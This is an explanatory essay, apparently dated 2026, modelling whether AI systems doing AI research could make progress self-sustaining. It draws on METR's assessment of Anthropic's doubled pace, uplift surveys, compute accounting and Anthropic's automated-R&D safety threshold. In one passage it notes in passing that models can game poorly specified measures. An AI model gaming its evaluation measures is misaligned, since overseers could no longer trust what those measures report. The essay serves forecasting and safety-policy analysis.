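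There is much less evidence that r is stable. Estimates of r differ between fields by a factor of four, and no field has enough data to show whether r stayed the same over time. As Chan and colleagues point out, r can't stay above 1 forever because software will eventually reach computational and physical limits.

AI is also not on a balanced growth path, since its inputs have surged and their mix keeps changing. Fast growth makes this less of a problem than elsewhere. With φ at 0.6 and efficiency growing threefold a year, a small gap between actual growth and the sustainable rate halves in about a year and a half. With Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy, it takes about 16 years. A ratio averaged over five or more years of AI data could therefore be useful, but one from a single year of rapid hiring probably isn't.

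The premise that fails most clearly is that AI research has a single, well-measured output. Stockfish's developers test every version of the chess engine on the same scale, but frontier AI has no similar measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would give a better estimate of how fast efficiency is growing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Those figures would help estimate how fast research effort is growing.

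## AI systems as an input to AI research

The idea production function takes research effort as given. But when AI models do part of the research, progress also raises research effort, because a better algorithm makes a more capable model, which helps find the next algorithm. Progress could then keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, or it could get a boost that fades, depending on how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible.

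### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done, and the easiest way to measure it is to ask researchers for an estimate. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of about 4 in a survey the company published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

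Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, an uplift of 4 means Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost their AI tools but worked four times as fast. The staff may have meant something weaker. If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job takes 55 percent as long, which is an uplift of about 1.8. Someone who mostly remembers the tenfold gains will report a higher number.

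METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These savings on individual tasks may overstate the overall gain in productivity, because people give agents tasks that agents do well, including some that people would not have done without AI.

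METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew that such impressions had matched measurements poorly in the past. An influential 2025 experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made software engineers less productive.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies an uplift above 2, though others at METR disagree. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* puts the uplift at 2.83, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time to get the most research done. In the Cobb-Douglas case, they still spend half their time coding, so they must be coding eight times as fast, and the uplift is 8^0.5.

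The uplift here barely depends on σ, the ease of replacing other research work with code. With σ at 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding to about a sixth of their time. To produce eight times as much code, they must be coding 23 times as fast, but they gain less from the speed, and the uplift is 2.7. With σ at 2, they spend five sixths of their time coding, so they produce the same amount of code by coding only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.9.

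The calculation doesn't work at σ = 0, where every result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. A commenter on Kwa's note calculated that code output could at most double in that case, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on other work. An eightfold rise in code output means either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the new code adds little to research.

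The second possibility is the main weakness of the estimate, because Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If half of today's code is unnecessary, useful code has increased fourfold rather than eightfold, and the uplift is 2. The uplift also depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. If it was 30 percent instead of half, the uplift falls to 8^0.3, or 1.9.

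Experiments can avoid most of these problems by giving every participant the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task that had an exact score, and models tend to do best on such tasks. Counting only active human time also leaves out the cost of the agents' work.

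Research effort rises by less than these uplift figures, because uplift multiplies the effective number of researchers but does not change experimental compute. If researchers have a weight of 0.5, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies effort by 1.7, and an uplift of 4 doubles it.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. Model capabilities, C, then rise by ε_CA percent, where ε_CA is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to efficiency. Each percent of extra capability raises research effort by ε_RC percent. The flow of new ideas therefore rises by φ percent directly, because of the larger stock of ideas, and by λ·ε_RC·ε_CA percent through the extra effort.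 The growth rate of A increases only if the flow rises by more than A itself did:

φ + λ · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1−φ gives

r · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

since r is λ/(1−φ). The product measures how much of each improvement comes back. At 0.5, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms pays for another half a percent, then a quarter, and the series dies out. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. Full automation of research isn't enough to guarantee this, because a low enough r would still bring the product below 1.

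For the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, although the evidence that algorithms depend on scale casts doubt on this. One more ECI point then takes about 15 percent more efficiency (1/6.5), so it must add at least 15 percent more research effort to keep the loop going. The ECI's units are arbitrary, but they don't affect whether the loop keeps going. If each point were half as large, the same efficiency gain would add twice as many points, and each point would add half as much effort.

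The best available evidence puts the product below that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Nobody had shown by then that AI helped engineers. If uplift was 1 at that time and has since risen to 4, each point has added ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent, and the product is 0.56.

Even that is a high estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and because it applies only to people's work, which is just part of research effort. The table shows the product under other assumptions over the same 16 points. In the last three columns, researchers have half the weight in research effort.

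| Return to research, r | Uplift of 4, counted in full | Uplift of 4, half weight | Uplift of 2.83, half weight | Uplift of 2, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to estimate ε_RC from budgets. If a laboratory divides its spending well, ε_RC equals inference compute's share of research spending multiplied by γ, the proportional increase in copies of a model that is worth as much as one more ECI point. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, or 15 to 30 percent more copies per point. Anthropic used about 12 percent of its R&D compute for AI-driven research in July 2026. With r at 1, that share gives a product between 0.12 and 0.23, close to the figures for an uplift of 2 to 2.83. The product would reach 1 if inference took half the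 research budget at the higher value of γ, or all of it at the lower value. But the estimates of γ predate reasoning models and combine two studies that used different tasks.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 12 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 25 percent. The METR pilot is weak evidence of such a change. If its two models were five ECI points apart, about four months of progress at the recent pace, and the 1.8-fold speed-up applied to all research labour, the product would be 0.38 at half weight. That is higher than most of the averages in the table but still well below 1.

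In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call its calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

### Tasks that AI can't do

A product above 1 today might not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient less than doubles overall efficiency, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the processes it is good at improving, then stalls on the rest.

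Task-based models apply this problem to research itself. They build on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on AI and economic growth, in which the tasks that still need people limit total output. The alternative is to treat all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli finds that implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

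In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share s of research tasks, and people must do the others. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the labour that a fixed stock of inference chips supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents. Research effort is

R = [s^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as s is below X/(X+L). Above that share there is too little AI labour to go round, so people do some of the tasks that AI could do, and effort is simply X + L. The table uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ between tasks. Effort is 1 when people do everything.

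| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 958 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises effort from 4.3 to 5.8. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent does not increase effort if AI labour stays at ten times human labour. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs growth in both AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies and the ceiling in the last column.

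Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of research effort produces 1.07 doublings of AI labour (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that draw every input from its uncertainty range, progress accelerates indefinitely in 49 percent of cases. AI labour is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of them. Almost half the uncertainty about the outcome comes from how fast efficiency is growing. Acceleration sustains itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

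The result for the ceiling rests on a bolder assumption. Tadepalli infers how fast AI takes over tasks from METR's time horizons by assuming that very long tasks become rarer at a regular rate as their length increases. If, for example, the share of tasks above a given length halves whenever the length quadruples, then a fourfold longer time horizon halves the share left to people. This assumes that when AI can't do a task, the only reason is its length. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, instead expects that AI will do whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but products ship only moderately faster. If some of the work between tasks never shrinks, the ceiling stops rising.

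Tadepalli's even odds and Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent are compatible because they describe different stages. The 9 percent measures how much capability has added while people still did most of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, when AI does nearly everything and effort rises in step with AI labour. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough later, and the long-run condition doesn't show when that would happen.

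### Revenue and compute

So far the stock of chips has stayed fixed, but a more capable model also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In 2026, Tom Davidson and three co-authors derived a general condition for growth with several such loops. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it to AI. Written with compute's weight in research effort, α, their condition becomes

r · ε_RC · ε_CA + ε_YC · (ε_CT + ε_CD) + r · α · ε_CA · ε_YC > 1

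where ε_YC is the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, and ε_CT and ε_CD are those of capability with respect to training compute and data. The first term is the loop through AI research labour. In the second, revenue buys training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. In the third, it buys compute for research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

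Cunningham and colleagues leave the estimation for later work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8 percent per point. If we leave out data, the second term is 0.078 × 6.5, or 0.51. With r at 1 and α at 0.5, the third term is 0.26. The research loop adds 0.21, based on an uplift of 2.83 at half weight, for a total of 0.98.

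That sum probably overstates how strong the loops are today. Using it means attributing all revenue growth to better models, though some of it came from customers discovering what older models could do. It also means assuming that compute grows in proportion to revenue, though companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money. And although one company can spend its revenue on chips at the going price, the whole industry would push the price up by doing so. If Y is national income instead of a company's revenue, the loop is far weaker. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

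Economic loops are also slow because data centres take years to build, and a loop's speed matters as well as its strength. In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration makes technology infinite within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time each trip round the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If training and testing always take at least a month, only five generations fit into that time. Progress can still grow faster than exponentially under such a limit, but it never becomes infinite.

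### Naam's objections

In the best-known sceptical case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) applies Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The table of products above gives figures in the same range. With r at 1 and researchers at half weight, an uplift of 2.83 gives 0.21 and an uplift of 2 gives 0.14, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger in the first case and seven times stronger in the second. Naam still expects very fast progress, and he allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

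Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the argument in four points: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

The need for exponentially growing resources does little to settle whether progress will accelerate, because it holds in every model with φ below 1, including those in which progress accelerates. The outcome depends on whether better AI supplies the extra effort faster than the requirement grows, and r already accounts for that requirement. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith counts on Naam's side, find that progress has sped up even though each unit of it has become more expensive, so the two can evidently happen together.

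Naam's claim that there is no acceleration has held up least well. METR's study of Anthropic, published six weeks later, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Naam could reply that one company's speed-up doesn't make the loop self-sustaining, which is true by Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

His point about diminishing returns to capability matters most because it concerns ε_RC, the term with the least evidence. The best reply comes from the history of AI in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay Smith quotes, notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. For years each gain in capability had added almost nothing to mathematical research, and then a few more gains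 added a great deal. An average over the early years would have badly underestimated the later ones, and the calibration behind Naam's five to ten is the same kind of average.

AI research, though, may not have tests as good as the proof checking available in mathematics. Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that a better learning algorithm usually helps far outside the field it came from. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

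The evidence on research judgement is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. But METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and designing evaluations is the work Wu had in mind. The reply from mathematics is therefore convincing for improving a training algorithm against a fixed score, but much less so for deciding what to score.

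Naam has since considered whether AI researchers could make up for their weaknesses with numbers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel add as much as their developers hope. The estimates of λ support him. If λ is about 0.4, as estimated for Stockfish, a thousand times the research effort raises the flow of new ideas only 16-fold, even if compute for experiments grows as fast as the number of agents.

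## What explains the faster progress of 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before. Over the same period, the company added staff and chips, and its researchers got much more help from AI. Growth accounting should be able to divide the speedup among these causes. An input can explain part of the speedup only if it rose above its earlier trend, because growth along that trend produced the old pace.

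### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models without restriction.

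The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so if Anthropic's effective compute used to multiply by 10 every year, it would now multiply by about 80 (10^1.9).

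Newer unreleased models raised this figure to 1.9, from an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in the documentation of one of Anthropic's Haiku models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as one jump, at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace.

The choice of method matters more than statistical noise. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. METR's overall judgement is a doubling on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

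### The 80 percent judgement

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This weakens the earlier suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview might simply have been an unusually large model, in which case progress would later slow again. METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

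Reasoning models could be one such cause, and a rough calculation suggests that their effect was large. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eleven months into METR's nineteen-month baseline period. Epoch AI's rates are 6 index points a year for other models and 14 for reasoning models, which would average 9.4 over the baseline period. A steady 14 points a year afterwards would then look like a 1.5-fold acceleration even if AI had given researchers no help. These rates come from all companies and may not fit Anthropic, but 1.5 is at the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

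METR may have had good evidence against this explanation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Anthropic also withheld key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which a growth accountant would want most. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible readings, and that even its own staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, remained very uncertain.

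Cotra works out how much uplift AI would have to give researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from growth in training compute, which did not speed up. If algorithms supply half to two thirds of normal progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms depend on both researchers and experimental compute. If the two have equal weight and there is no extra compute, the uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires an uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises this to about 10, because faster research makes new ideas harder to find sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

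### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on November 28, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy the compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute.

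Tadepalli uses a Cobb-Douglas function with weights from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress = (K · L)^0.55 · E^0.45

K is the uplift from AI, and L and E are again researchers and experimental compute. Suppose that the laboratory can't quickly hire more people, that each unit of progress is worth a fixed amount, and that compute has a fixed price. The laboratory will buy compute until the progress from one more unit is worth exactly the price of that unit. This point comes at the same ratio of E to K·L whatever the uplift, so when K doubles, the laboratory doubles E.

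An uplift of 2 therefore has two effects. More productive researchers multiply progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together they double it. Measured in logarithms, AI's direct contribution is 55 percent and compute's is 45 percent. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this gives

- 0.80 × 0.55 = 44 percent for AI
- 0.80 × 0.45 = 36 percent for experimental compute
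- 20 percent for everything else.

The three parts of a doubled pace are factors of 1.36, 1.28 and 1.15, which multiply to 2. The uplift needed from AI is also much smaller than in Cotra's calculation. With these weights, AI would need to multiply researchers' work by 5.3 to 7.4 to make algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast if compute stayed on trend, but only by 2.5 to 3 if compute rose by the same factor as researchers' work.

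Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

The argument depends on a growing budget. If Anthropic had a fixed sum to divide between staff and chips, then under the Cobb-Douglas function it would spend the same share on compute at any uplift, and so would buy no extra compute. Its budget did grow. By You's estimate, its compute spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against about $6.8 billion in 2025, which is growth of nearly fivefold a year, up from 2.7-fold during 2025. But spending has grown about fourfold a year on average since 2023, so whether compute rose far above its trend depends on which years are used to measure the trend. These totals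 also include compute for serving customers.

Faster spending also does not show that AI uplift caused the increase in spending. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year. A company with that much new money might have bought the chips even without AI uplift.

### If extra compute gets more expensive

A fixed price for compute is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A laboratory that wants more chips for experiments has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and from paying customers, and it will give up the least valuable uses first. Suppose that the cost of one more unit rises in proportion to E^η. The laboratory then increases its compute by less than the uplift, and AI's share of their joint effect becomes

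(0.55 + η) / (1 + η)

The table shows the result for different rates of increase. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that AI and the extra compute together caused 80 percent of the acceleration.

| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | Increase in compute at an uplift of 2 | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
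| 15% | 1.7-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 85% | 68% |

The headline result that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile, because a 15 percent rise in cost with each doubling would overturn it. A rise of that size is plausible, since chip rents rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. The broader point is more robust. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that costs would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share of the joint effect in the equation above to reach 80 percent. Even then, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be only 64 percent, and it would be lower still if researchers and compute are complements.

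Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow in reallocating its chips. AI would be credited with 80 percent of the joint effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. That seems unlikely, given that OpenAI cut the chips for one kind of training by 59 percent in a week.

The weights could be wrong in either direction. A labour weight of 0.9 would bring AI's share close to METR's figure, but Tadepalli finds that implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. OpenAI's reported research compute and salaries in 2024 give a compute weight of 0.59. At that weight, AI's share at a fixed price would fall to 33 percent, and the cost would have to rise by about 50 percent with each doubling to bring the share up to half. Most of these assumptions could be replaced with data if laboratories published the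 compute figures Anthropic wants for a year or two, with experiments listed separately.

### What AI caused and what it contributed

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they can be measuring different things. METR's 80 percent could be correct if the comparison is with how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI tools. Without the tools, Anthropic would also lose its reason to buy the extra compute, so the gains from that compute count as caused by AI. Tadepalli's 44 percent estimates how much faster AI would have made research if experimental compute had stayed on its old trend. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of the added compute. But if Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, AI didn't cause those effects, and 80 percent is too high under either comparison.

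When researchers and compute are complements, the answer to the second question depends on which input is added first. Suppose σ = 0.5, with the same weights, an uplift of 2 and twice the compute. Adding AI first would multiply research effort by 1.38, which is 46 percent of the full doubling on a log scale. If the compute came first, adding AI would raise effort from 1.29 to 2, which is 63 percent of the doubling. Much of the gain comes from having both, as with Transformers and training compute.

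To predict what a cap on research compute would achieve, a government needs an estimate that holds compute fixed, and Tadepalli concludes that such caps would work better than METR's figure implies. The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That is less clear if over a third of the speed-up came from additional experimental compute, unless compute that the company bought because of AI counts as part of AI's contribution.

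Months earlier, the measured speedup was already close to a factor of 2. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

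### OpenAI's pretraining losses

A second company's data also show a break in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text before seeing it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct fragment.

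Loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out an internal one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A steeper line is surprising because scaling laws predict the opposite. The reducible part of a model's loss shrinks as a power of effective compute, so steady growth in effective compute should produce smaller and smaller drops. But the sevenfold ratio is large in great part because the first line is so flat. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, roughly as much as that line gives for the whole period from 2022 to early 2026. For nearly three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's base models improved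 slowly on this measure while its products got much better, largely through reasoning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so the record leaves out much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. The safer conclusion is that pre-training has not plateaued (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Converting these losses into a growth rate for algorithms requires knowing the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero and about 130 times if it is 0.5, using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers. The losses also don't show how much of the gain came from training compute. OpenAI's data centres tripled their electrical capacity during 2025, just before the break, and METR's finding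 that training compute wasn't responsible applies only to Anthropic. The record is good evidence that pretraining sped up at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up discovery, public records should show it too. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithms.

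They found the sharpest change in security. People had reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and reported 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. Many of the new flaws are minor, however: 22 of the 36 in cURL had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of newly reported flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10 percent. (Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.)

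In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. Paper counts are a poor measure of value, so METR also checked lists of famous open problems and found three on which AI had produced solutions in 2026. In August, METR called this weak evidence of faster progress. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open then, but an AI model has since solved one of them, as Patel noted, which makes the evidence stronger.

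The third category is closest to AI research, and there METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. The chess engine Stockfish, which supplied the best estimate of the return to research, still gains about 50 Elo points a year. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the engine 0.6 percent faster. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has made five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.

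METR finds this somewhat puzzling, since AI has done well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on better chess engines. The most important algorithms may also be secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier language models. A shortage of experimental compute could hold back outsiders in some fields, though it explains little in nanoGPT, where a run takes minutes. Small effects are also hard to see in a few months of data. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 31 percent. The public series are therefore consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, but they don't support the idea that AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress everywhere.

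### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

A one-time improvement in AI tools can double the pace of research, but the speedup fades. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow threefold a year, with λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.6, and that new tools suddenly raise effort 5.7-fold. Efficiency then improves twice as fast, since 5.7^0.4 is about 2. If effort goes back to growing threefold a year from its new level, the pace falls to 1.5 times its old level after one year and 1.3 times after two, because the easier ideas run out sooner.

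To keep the doubled pace, effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If staff and compute still supply the old threefold growth, AI has to supply another factor of three every year. With a labour weight of 0.55 and no additional compute, the uplift from AI would have to grow 7.4-fold a year. A full year at twice the old pace would therefore be evidence that uplift is rising quickly. But METR fitted one slope to a year of scores, so it is hard to tell a steady doubled pace from a large jump that has begun to fade.

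Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter condition, because AI would have to supply the whole ninefold growth in effort without more staff or chips. Even if Cotra's tenfold uplift had arrived entirely within the past year, it would have raised effort only 3.5-fold (10^0.55). On a logarithmic scale, that is 0.58 of the required growth. A higher estimate of efficiency growth wouldn't change this fraction, because it would raise the return to research and the speed of progress by the same proportion. The earlier growth rate of effort matters more. If effort had been doubling each year, the fraction would be 0.91.

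Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But compute spending is growing nearly fivefold a year, so progress could speed up further even if the feedback loop from AI doing AI research remained too weak to sustain itself.

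## Turning the models into forecasts

The simplest forecast extends a trend. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, a forecaster multiplies by 2.5 for every year ahead. An idea production function fitted to the same years gives the same forecast as long as compute and staff keep growing at their old rates. The function is therefore worth the extra work only if those rates will change or AI will do more of the research.

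### The procedure

A forecast based on inputs takes five steps:

1. Project compute and researchers separately for each year, in operations and people rather than dollars.
2. Combine them into research effort with a Cobb-Douglas or CES function. If AI systems do part of the research, multiply the number of researchers by that year's uplift.
3. Use the idea production function to find the year's gain in algorithmic efficiency.
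4. Multiply efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, convert that into a capability such as task length, and use the capability to set the next year's uplift.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different parameter values and report the spread.

For the third step, a forecaster can take the equation that Erdil and colleagues fitted to the chess engine Stockfish, assume values for its parameters, and use it to find the next value of A. Erdil and colleagues estimated the parameters from known values of A.

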